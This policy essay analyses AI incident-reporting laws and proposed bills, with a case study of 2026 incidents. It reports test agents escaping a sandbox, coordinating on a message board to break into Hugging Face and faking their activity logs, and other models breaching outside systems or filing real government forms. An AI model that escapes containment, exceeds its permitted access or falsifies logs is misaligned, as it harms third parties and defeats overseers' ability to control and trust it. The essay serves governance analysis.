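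Two of the model's assumptions hold under the American state laws for AI developers. The laws penalise developers for failing to report but not for reporting needlessly, and their short forms leave little room to explain how serious an event is. The EU Code's first report conveys much more, so extra reports would do less to dilute the information.

The model doesn't account well for how much AI developers have to lose by reporting. A bank reports somebody else's suspected crime and, by FinCEN's estimate, spends between half an hour and three hours of staff time on the form, whereas a developer reports its own failure, and the report may reach the attorney general who can sue it. That risk discourages reporting as a very large fee would. Because state penalties are modest, developers are more likely to report too little than too much.

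### What minor reports are worth

In the model, a report is useful only if it helps investigators pick out one guilty transaction. A regulator that wants to learn from incidents can also use reports that lead to no investigation. Suppose one developer reports that an AI model switched off a log during routine work. Officials may reasonably do nothing. But if four developers report the same behaviour in the same month, officials learn that it isn't a quirk of one company's training. They would not learn this under a high threshold, because none of the four incidents would be reported.

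This argument depends on someone comparing the reports, and on the reports being detailed enough to compare. A two-line notice on the first day won't be detailed enough, but it lets officials decide whether to act now. The bank regulators' 36-hour notice, which can be a phone call, takes little time to give or receive. Legal review is the hidden burden, since a company that fears a lawsuit may spend days of lawyers' time on two sentences. Legal protection for the contents of reports would reduce that work more than a simpler form would.

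Better sorting can also help. The ICO's phone line screened out doubtful cases before anyone filled in a form, and the SEC's staff got companies to sort their own incidents into two categories. A severity label on each report would convey some of the information that Takáts's bank couldn't. But if companies feared penalties for understating severity, they would label everything urgent, which would make the labels useless.

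### How many AI reports would overload an office?

Suppose that 15 companies train models above the computing threshold and that a state office has five analysts, each with 1,500 hours a year for incident reports, or 7,500 hours in total. Suppose also that an analyst needs three hours to read a minor report, ask a question or two and file it, and 40 hours to follow up a serious one.

| Reports per developer | Reports a year | Hours at 3 per report | Hours at 40 per report |
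|---|---|---|---|
| One every 12 years, CISA's implied average for CIRCIA | 1 or 2 | 4 | 50 |
| Two a year | 30 | 90 | 1,200 |
| One a month | 180 | 540 | 7,200 |
| One a week | 780 | 2,340 | 31,200 |
| One a day | 5,475 | 16,425 | 219,000 |

If every report needed full follow-up, the office could handle about 190 reports a year, or roughly one a month from each developer. If none did, it could handle 2,500. More realistically, analysts would read every report and follow up one in 10. That would take an average of seven hours a report, so the office could handle about 1,070 a year, or one from each developer every five days.

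On the same assumptions, CIRCIA's 26,000 reports a year would occupy about 53 analysts if all were minor and about 700 if all were serious. The concern that reports will overwhelm the government therefore has some force for a law that covers 316,000 organisations, but very little for one that covers 15. The state laws' four categories are so narrow that even two reports a year from each developer seems high.

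Having few reporting companies limits an office's workload only if the threshold keeps the number of reports from each company low. A rule that covers individual harms, as Europe's does, can generate reports in proportion to the number of users. If a chatbot had 500 million users and one in a million suffered a reportable harm each year, its developer would have to file 500 reports a year. At 40 hours each, they would take 20,000 hours. The EU Code lets a company group similar incidents, which would reduce the load considerably.

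A duty to report every attempt by a model to get around a control could produce even more reports. If a developer runs a million coding sessions a day and its monitoring software flags one in 10,000, it would have to file 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year, which is more than CISA expects from all critical infrastructure. The "materially increased catastrophic risk" condition in the state laws prevents this, but it leaves the judgment to the developer.

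Shortening the deadline doesn't change how many incidents qualify, but it can require the office to have someone read reports at night and on Sundays. Even if no reports arrive, staffing one desk around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or almost six analysts, which is more than this office has. A rota of analysts on call at home would cost less. California avoids part of the problem by having 24-hour notices go to an authority such as the police, who already work around the clock.

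## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about the new AI deadlines?

In July 2026, six months after California's 15-day rule took effect, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. The state's Office of Emergency Services judged that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, soon enough to meet either a 15-day or a 72-hour deadline counted from the day it connected the attack to its own agents. Other incidents took much longer to become public. In November the state attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it among other things of withholding details from his investigators.

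### The attack on Hugging Face

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks without step-by-step human direction, in a sandbox, a test environment that is supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, they got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models and datasets, because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test.

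METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later studied what the agents had done. According to Mission Local's summary of the findings, about 1,200 of them had found an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs.

The main dates are these:

- **27 June:** a monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff trace it to agents using the message board to move through the network, and decide that the test need not stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
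- **11 to 13 July:** the agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about it the same day, apparently without suspecting its own agents.
- **19 July:** OpenAI detects suspicious activity inside its own network.
- **20 July:** OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some access credentials that its investigators have found. Hugging Face replies that it has already cancelled them, and OpenAI realises that it is looking at the same attack.
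- **21 July:** OpenAI makes the connection public.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the dates of the attack and of OpenAI's findings. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* describes the exchange over the credentials.

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack three days after it ended. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it was still assessing whether it had lost partner or customer data. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face later found that the only customer content the agents had reached was five datasets that seemed related to the test.

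By OpenAI's own dates, it told Hugging Face about the attack after nine days, from 11 to 20 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts from the weekend of the attack. Nearly all of the delay was in detection. OpenAI took eight days to notice that something was wrong and one more to work out what it was. It told Hugging Face that same day and the public the next day.

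### Why California expected no report

On 10 August, a California Assembly committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the Office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

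Nobody had been hurt and the financial damage was limited, which rules out the three categories of critical safety incident that require actual harm. That leaves only the fourth category, which covers models that deceive their developer. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) find each element of that category open to dispute.

**Deception.** The agents got round OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which could count as deceiving the company. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. "Deception" is also hard to apply to software if it depends on what an agent intended. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, no public evidence showed whether the agents had tried to hide their conduct. METR's finding about the faked logs, published on 26 August, makes this element much easier to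 satisfy. Snow had testified 16 days earlier, so the Office may have formed its view without that finding.

**The exemption for tests.** The law exempts an evaluation only if it was designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. KQED describes the exemption more broadly, reporting that it expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena note that OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking skill on a set task in a controlled environment. As far as they know, nobody at OpenAI had planned for an attack on a real company. A test of Anthropic's Mythos model in April illustrates the distinction. A researcher challenged an early version to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. The model did that, then also found a way to the wider internet, which arguably was not part of the test.

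Arnold and Llerena think **materially increased catastrophic risk** would be the hardest element to meet. Autonomous hacking ability raises the possible consequences of an agent's actions, but so do most improvements in AI models. An attack with limited losses and no injuries is also several steps away from mass casualties.

Unsupervised cyberattacks and escapes from a developer's control are both on the statute's list of catastrophic risks, as O'Melveny notes, and the agents did both. However, the definition also requires a larger scale than the attack had. Hundreds of agents cooperating to attack a hospital network might pose a risk that large, but the incident showed only that they could attack a company that stores datasets.

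The word "increased" is also hard to apply because the act gives no baseline. If the baseline is earlier models, the developer has to show that the new model is more dangerous. If it is what the developer believed the day before, any attack that surprises the developer could qualify.

The Office's conclusion is defensible on the risk element but would be much weaker if it rested on the exemption for tests. The words Mission Local quotes don't show which element the Office thought was missing.

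Arnold and Llerena's larger objection is that a developer has no duty to report until it knows the answers to these questions, although a report is meant to help find them. For example, OpenAI chose to give outside researchers access to the logs, and they did not publish the evidence on deception until late August.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local he believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. OpenAI opposed that bill but has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

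### When would a report have been due?

If the attack had counted as a reportable incident and the 72-hour rules of New York and Illinois had already been in force, whether OpenAI met the deadline would depend on which day the 72 hours began.

| Clock start | What OpenAI had learned | 72 hours end | 15 days end | Public statement of 21 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents were using a message board to move through its network | 30 June | 12 July | Too late for both |
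| 19 July | Suspicious activity inside its network | 22 July | 3 August | In time for both |
| 20 July | Its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August | In time for both |

The last row is the most natural count for the attack itself. By that count, OpenAI's voluntary statement came two days before the 72-hour limit and 14 days before California's. It also reached more people than a confidential report to the Office would have. But a public statement isn't a filing, so OpenAI would still have had to send the Office a separate short report if the duty had existed.

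Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and gone to the police. Once OpenAI had asked it to cancel the credentials, at least one outsider knew enough to connect OpenAI to the break-in, so silence would have been risky. The July dates therefore don't show that companies disclose faster than the law would make them, and they are weak evidence of how quickly a company would disclose an incident that no victim had noticed.

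For the first row, the answer depends on which event was reportable. If it was the agents' defeat of OpenAI's internal controls, rather than their later attack on Hugging Face, staff may have had the essential facts on 27 June. New York's deadline would then have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the agents compromised that company, and California's on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. This is one of the few cases in which a 72-hour deadline could have warned officials before an attack when a 15-day deadline would not have. But the on-call staff saw no need to stop the test, and a company that didn't consider the activity serious would probably not have reported it to the state as evidence of catastrophic risk. In New York or Illinois, a court could disagree with the staff about what the facts supported.

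The reporting window could also open on a later date. If OpenAI learned only in August that its agents had faked their logs, it could say that it had no reason to suspect deception until then, so its window opened in August. The elements of one incident category can be found weeks apart, and the window arguably doesn't open until the last one is discovered.

An investigator choosing among these dates would want to know what OpenAI's staff knew and when. The outside review by METR and Redwood Research did not cover this. At OpenAI's request, the two organizations agreed not to assess how effectively the company had investigated and fixed the problem, according to Mission Local. Published accounts differ on the period the review covered. Mission Local gives 26 June to 13 July, which includes the June alert, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*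 (2026) gives only 7 to 13 July. Mission Local also reports that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May.

The EU Code of Practice would have fit the attack better than any of the state laws. OpenAI has signed it, and the code's five-day limit for reporting cyberattacks, counted from 20 July, expired on 25 July. OpenAI could dispute whether the EU rules apply to the main model in the attack, which it had not released. Even if they did apply, the Commission could not enforce the reporting duty until 2 August.

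### Australia's Medicare and Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's agents also reached non-public data on Australian government websites on 18 June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The case involved Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

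The notice came 84 days after the access. OpenAI discovered the access in August, but the exact date isn't known, so detection took 44 to 74 days and reporting took another 10 to 40. The 10 September notice would have met a 15-day deadline only if OpenAI had learned of the access on or after 26 August. It would have missed a 72-hour deadline on any August discovery date.

In the Australian case, detection again took longer than reporting, but the reporting delay was also long. The victim in the Hugging Face case had found the attack and announced it itself, while in the Australian case the developer seems to have known about the intrusion first. Breach laws place the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data, and it can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. The victim's reporting deadline may therefore not start until the developer tells it what happened.

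The state AI laws require a developer to report to a government office, but not to the organisation that its model broke into. The GDPR deals with a similar problem by requiring data processors to tell the companies they work for about breaches.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's statement, that its models had broken into outside systems during tests dating back to April. There were three victims, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). For the earliest test, disclosure came between 91 and 120 days after the event, but the dates don't show how much of that time passed before Anthropic recognised the breaches. If it recognised them on or after 15 July, it disclosed them within 15 days, and if on or after 27 July, within 72 hours. Anthropic may have reviewed old tests because of what had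 happened at OpenAI, in which case it would have been very slow to detect the breaches but quite quick to report them.

| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Who heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 8 days to the first suspicion, 9 to the connection | Same day; 1 day for the public | Hugging Face, then everyone |
| Australian Medicare | 44 to 74 days | 10 to 40 days | Australian government |
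| Anthropic's tests | Part of a total of 91 to 120 days for the earliest | The rest of that total | The public |

Meta disclosed a breakout of its own within days of OpenAI's announcement. Reuters linked OpenAI to an incident in May that the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

### What California's attorney general alleges

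California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026), 71 days after the company linked its agents to the attack. Also in August, a group of state attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, demanded more openness from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

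Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance statute. Both laws are much older than SB 53. The state mainly argues that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a sandbox it knew to be weak, while assuring the public that it had everything under control. No court has ruled on these claims.

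The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, for weeks before the attack, that its agents had left the test environment. It also alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report dates the first suspicious activity to 19 July, a day before that conversation. Both accounts can be true, because the activity OpenAI saw on the 19th was inside its own network. But a reporting window could start from either event, and a regulator would have to decide which one counted as discovery.

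The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the suit, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed about a third of the incidents. The larger figure counts losses of control, not successful attacks, and many of these incidents may have been brief and harmless. Few, if any, would meet SB 53's threshold.

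According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, according to the attorney general's office, the full scope of the problem is unknown because the company had not answered the office's detailed questions.

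OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and said the company would keep working with Bonta's office. In the autumn, he had said that OpenAI had notified the affected organisations.

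In one episode in the complaint, the delay came after detection, not before it as in July. On 20 September an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. A court could count violations very differently, and the orders the state wants, including one that would make OpenAI give up profits, could cost far more. SB 53's $1 million maximum would apply only if OpenAI had a duty to report.

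A timely report under SB 53 would not have given Bonta what he wanted, because the law requires only a few short items, which would have added little to what OpenAI had published by 21 July.

### Has anyone filed a report?

There is no public evidence that anyone filed a critical safety incident report in California, or a serious incident report with the EU's AI Office, for any of these events. That proves very little, because California's reports are confidential and neither companies nor officials have to disclose that a report exists. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities about the Hugging Face attack. That contact could have been a phone call to the FBI, a precautionary filing with California's Office of Emergency Services, or a report to the AI Office under the Code.

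At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held it, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said it was no secret that none of the frontier companies met the law's thresholds for an incident report when it passed. If so, legislators adopted a reporting duty that they did not expect to apply immediately. A year without reports could then mean either that companies complied fully or that they failed to report incidents, and outsiders could not tell which.

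Outsiders can check SB 53's other duties more easily because these require companies to publish documents. In February a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Fortune, *OpenAI violated California’s AI safety law*, 2026). In September the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). By contrast, only the office that should have received a confidential report can tell that it is missing, and that office may not know there was anything to report.

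Confidentiality hides several other facts that would help to judge the law:

- whether the Office has discussed a doubtful case with a developer and advised it not to file;
- whether OpenAI's regular summaries to the Office of risks from internal use mentioned agents leaving their sandboxes before July;
- whether any report that does exist arrived on time.

The Office's first annual summary, due from January 2027, may show how many critical safety incidents developers reported. A count of zero would mean that no developer reported one in a year when, by the state's account, OpenAI alone lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but it wouldn't show whether any of those episodes should have been reported.

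## Should AI deadlines be shortened, staged or given a lower threshold?

Members of Congress, California officials and OpenAI all proposed changes to AI incident reporting between June and November 2026. The proposed deadlines range from 48 hours to seven days, and most of the plans would also make more events reportable. Breach laws offer two decades of experience with changing deadlines and expanding what must be reported, but that experience applies only where AI incidents resemble breaches.

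### Where AI incidents resemble breaches

A developer that has just found an agent outside its test environment seldom knows what the agent did there, just as a company that has just found a breach seldom knows how far the intruder got. For example, outside researchers did not publish evidence that OpenAI's agents had faked their logs until more than a month after the attack. Both kinds of company can send a short notice early but a reliable account only later, which favours staged reporting.

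Amir and colleagues found that listed companies tended to disclose milder cyberattacks and withhold severe ones. AI developers have the same motive to withhold, because they also fear the consequences of reporting. Changing the length of the deadline does little to reduce that fear, and legal protection for what a company reports would do more.

The company that must report also controls the evidence, and it decides which logs to examine and on what date a suspicion became knowledge. Lin and She's study of insider share sales suggests that some managers misstate that date. This weakens any deadline counted from a moment that only the company can see, and it is a reason to rely on record-keeping duties and inspections more than on a deadline of any particular length.

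### Where they differ

Thefts of personal data often come to light through people outside the company. Criminals sell the data or demand a ransom, customers see strange charges, and banks notice fraud on cards that were all used at the same shop. An incident inside an AI developer's own network may leave outsiders nothing to notice.

Even an outsider who holds evidence of an AI incident may not recognise it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the public learned of them when Anthropic disclosed the episode in October. The department had the applications all along,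 but it would have had little reason to link incomplete forms to an AI incident.

The case for a low threshold is stronger when an incident has no outside witnesses, because officials may have no other way to learn of an event that falls below the threshold. The case for inspections is also stronger, because in Laube and Böhme's model a company with no chance of being found out stays silent whatever the penalty, and a shorter deadline does not change that.

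Breach laws cover almost every business, while the state AI laws cover only a handful. With so few companies reporting, officials have time to read about minor events, which also favours a lower threshold. They can also settle doubtful cases by phone, as the UK's ICO did for thousands of callers after the GDPR took effect.

Logs can usually establish unauthorised access by showing that someone without permission opened a file. An AI model, however, has permission to use its developer's computers, so staff have to decide whether it went beyond what they intended and whether they could have stopped it, which may take weeks. If a law makes "loss of control" the only trigger for reporting, the clock may start very late, even if the deadline is short.

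The first report could be based on something staff can observe, such as an agent connecting to a computer outside its test environment, with the question of control left for the full report. I think this would be a better remedy than allowing more time.

The number of stolen records sets a rough limit on the damage from a data breach, but an AI incident has no similar limit because the developer may still be running the model or may be about to train a more capable one. This favours early notice and reports of near misses, though early notice helps only if someone can act on it, either by stopping the model or by warning others. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement in July, which suggests that one developer's report can prompt others to check their systems.

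### California's 48 hours

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by California's Government Operations Agency, recommends shortening the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and expanding the reporting of safety incidents to government, according to CalMatters. The agency wrote the report with advice from four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services, and Governor Newsom released it on 18 November. In September, he had ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

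*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) gives the state's reasons. It cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. It also cites companies' efforts to use AI to build new AI, which the state warns could lead to more frequent incidents and a loss of human control.

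Under the state's current threshold, the 48-hour limit would not have changed the reporting of the Hugging Face attack, because the Office of Emergency Services found that the attack fell below that threshold. If the attack had counted, a 48-hour deadline starting on 20 July would have fallen on 22 July, a day after OpenAI's public statement. The choice of events California adds to the list is more important, but CalMatters does not name them in its account.

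It also matters when the clock starts. If engineers had strong evidence of an incident on Monday morning and a committee confirmed it on Friday morning, New York's 72 hours would end on Thursday. California's shorter 48-hour window could end three days later, on Sunday, if the state accepted that the company "discovered" the incident on Friday.

If developers reported no faster than British organisations reported data breaches, between two-fifths and four-fifths of their reports would miss a 48-hour limit. But many of those organisations were small, whereas frontier developers have security engineers and lawyers on call. SB 53's report has only four short items, so it takes little time to write. Deciding whether an episode "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" takes much longer, and two days is too little time to do it well. A 48-hour limit would work much better with a threshold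 that staff can check quickly.

The recommendations would also let the state order a shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, which would give officials a reason to want reports within two days. California's 24-hour notice already covers imminent danger, so the 48-hour limit would matter most for serious but less urgent events, such as a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone.

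Some of the less prominent recommendations may improve reporting more than the deadline would, because they would provide witnesses to internal incidents, which otherwise lack them. The agency wants independent auditors to test models, and suggests that state officials might assign the auditors instead of letting companies hire their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Another recommendation would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

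CalMatters' list of the recommendations does not include a higher penalty. With the maximum still at $1 million, a developer for which disclosure would cost $9 million would report only if it expected at least a 90 percent chance of discovery. Independent audits could raise that chance, but probably not to 90 percent.

None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them to put "full incident reporting" into law.

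### Seven days in the Moran bill

No federal law requires AI developers in general to report dangerous behaviour they find in testing. According to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a developer may have no clear duty to disclose such behaviour publicly if it has not exposed data, affected investors or harmed consumers.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 25 June, two days before OpenAI's staff received their first alert. He described it as an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS. Once developers know, or reasonably believe, that a reportable event has occurred, the bill would give them seven days to send the Commerce Department a detailed description. The department would have to require faster reports of any imminent or continuing risk of serious harm.

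The list of reportable events is far longer than in the state laws. It includes:

- behaviour showing that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get round safeguards or gain unauthorised access;
- theft of model weights, and attempted theft with a credible chance of success;
- capabilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
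- an unprompted demonstration that a model can greatly speed up AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious implications for security;
- near misses, in which only luck or someone else's action prevented serious harm.

The bill excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit, but only if the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in production. OpenAI designed its July test to elicit hacking, not an escape, so the exclusion would probably not have covered the attack.

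A lower threshold might have led to a report after the June alert. On 27 June, staff noticed the agents moving through OpenAI's network. Under Moran's bill, this could have been reportable as unauthorised access, without anyone having to judge whether catastrophic risk had increased. The report would have been due seven days later, on 4 July, a week before the agents attacked Hugging Face. New York's deadline is shorter, at 72 hours, but the incident probably would not have met the state's threshold.

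The same threshold could also overwhelm the department. Models often try to get round restrictions during ordinary work, and the first category sets no minimum severity, so a busy coding service could generate a hundred possible reports a day. The bill instructs the department to minimise ambiguity and undue burden, so the department could set a minimum severity or accept grouped reports. Without such a rule, Moran's category would repeat the GDPR's experience with low thresholds.

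Moran's bill deals better with fear of liability than the state laws do. Courts could not admit a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and governments could not use its contents to regulate or penalise the company. Governments could still use the contents to prevent danger or enforce the reporting duty. Evidence that investigators obtained independently would remain usable. But the ban on using reports "to regulate" could be too broad if it stopped agencies from applying what they learn to the same developer's later models.

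Each report must also state the date the developer discovered the information, a detail the state forms leave out. A company can report a false date, but the department could inspect its records and question its staff under oath.

The maximum penalty is $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. If a missing report is a continuing violation, as seems likely, failing to report for 30 days could cost up to $60 million. Again assuming disclosure costs $9 million, reporting would be cheaper than not reporting once the chance of discovery exceeded about 13 percent.

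The bill's main practical weakness is that the Commerce Department must first decide which models and developers it covers. The department would have 180 days to do so, but CISA missed the deadline for its CIRCIA rule by more than a year.

### 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the week OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Their earlier draft allowed 15 days for incident reports. The new bill allows 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

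The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the state laws' four categories of critical safety incident but removes the harm requirement from two of them. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control of the model would count, whether or not anyone is hurt. The category for deception keeps its "materially increased catastrophic risk" test. The hypothetical company whose weights an intruder stole in March 2027 owed no report to any of the three states, but under this bill it would owe one to the federal government within 72 hours.

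The bill does not define "loss of control." Companies would therefore face the same uncertainty that led to early filings under the SEC's materiality test, and they might over-report at first. The volume should still be manageable. According to the state, OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times. If 15 developers each reported 80 events a year, and analysts spent an average of seven hours on each report, the work would take 8,400 hours a year and require about six analysts.

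The bill would also override the state laws. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the override as limited to transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, and cites the sponsors' summary, which lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still enforce their general laws and their rules to protect minors. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call.

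The override would probably tighten incident reporting rules for developers. California's deadline would drop from 15 days to three, and developers would also have to report thefts and escapes that hurt nobody. States would no longer receive reports directly, though the bill refers to procedures for state attorneys general to opt in and receive some of them. States also could not set stricter rules, so California could not keep a 48-hour limit.

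The commentary objects that nothing in the bill ties its override of state laws to the federal duties, so if a court struck down the transparency requirements, the state laws could stay blocked with nothing in their place. It says one added sentence would fix the problem.

LegiScan lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Moran's bill went to the same committee. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. A Senate bill, S. 5601, would set a 72-hour limit for some defence suppliers. State Senator Scott Wiener, who has just won a seat in Congress, has promised to introduce AI safety legislation there.

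### What OpenAI and the White House have asked for

In August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The request, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, includes no new reporting deadline.

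Monitoring addresses detection, which took longer than any other stage in July and which reporting deadlines don't shorten. But officials learn nothing from a duty to monitor unless the developer must also report what it finds. The conduct OpenAI describes also closely matches the accident it had already disclosed. A duty to monitor for that conduct would not cover stolen weights or a model that deceives its developer without affecting anyone else's systems.

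In June, OpenAI proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois laws into a single federal law and then barring the states from regulating the same matters, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Congress would have to choose between California's 15-day reporting deadline and the 72-hour deadline in the other two states.

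The White House has also moved towards incident reporting without legislation. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up in October, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, but it did not specify a number of days, and its statement carries no penalty. Hoefer reports that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, is designing a process for laboratories to report to federal officials.

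### A lower threshold with slower reports

Arnold and Llerena would change the threshold first and leave most deadlines fairly relaxed. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even where nobody has been harmed, and of events that reveal something unexpected, show advanced capabilities in fields such as biology or expose a failure of safeguards. A company could report any of these without proving that the model had deceived anyone. They argue that a wide threshold places little burden on companies because the state laws require very little in a report. Legislatures could keep narrow categories for reports that take more work.

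One proposal would still require fast notice for a small group of severe incidents but allow more time for many others, including ones like the Hugging Face attack. Its supporters think a slower timetable would let staff concentrate on containing the problem. Where even quick reporting would get in the way, a company could send a simple notice first, then a full report once it had resolved the event or when officials asked for one.

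The breach evidence supports their view of the threshold, at least while so few companies have to report. Their case for slower reports on less severe incidents is weaker, because the company will usually have to decide at the start which incidents are severe. In June, OpenAI's staff judged that their test did not need to stop. They would surely have put the episode in the slower group, and a full report several weeks later would have arrived after the attack. Requiring a brief notice for every qualifying event would avoid this, though companies would have to file a few more forms.

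Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reports on models that companies use internally. They warn that tying a reporting duty to risk assessments gives companies a reason to skip the assessments, unless the law sets minimum requirements. SB 53 has roughly this flaw, since it requires regular summaries of any assessments a company makes of catastrophic risk from internal use.

| Proposal | First report due | Theft of weights that has hurt nobody | Agents attack another company and hurt nobody |
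|---|---|---|---|
| California's November recommendations | 48 hours | Depends on which events legislators add | Depends on which events legislators add |
| Moran's bill, H.R. 9477 | 7 days, sooner if the risk is imminent or continuing | Reportable | Probably reportable |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | 72 hours | Reportable | Probably reportable, as loss of control |
| OpenAI's August request | No new deadline | No change | Developer must monitor for it |
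| Arnold and Llerena | Fast for severe incidents, slower for most | Reportable | Reportable |

### Cost and the patchwork of state laws

Industry groups opposed these laws before they became law. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association said SB 53's "vague disclosure and reporting mandates" would add to companies' operational burdens, according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, urged Governor Hochul to veto New York's bill.

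Experience with breach reporting supports the complaint about vagueness. Companies unsure whether incidents were material made needless filings with the SEC until its staff gave clearer guidance, and several terms in the state AI laws are at least as unclear. The complaint about burden is harder to accept for a report of four short items, but it is stronger against the detailed account that Moran's bill requires.

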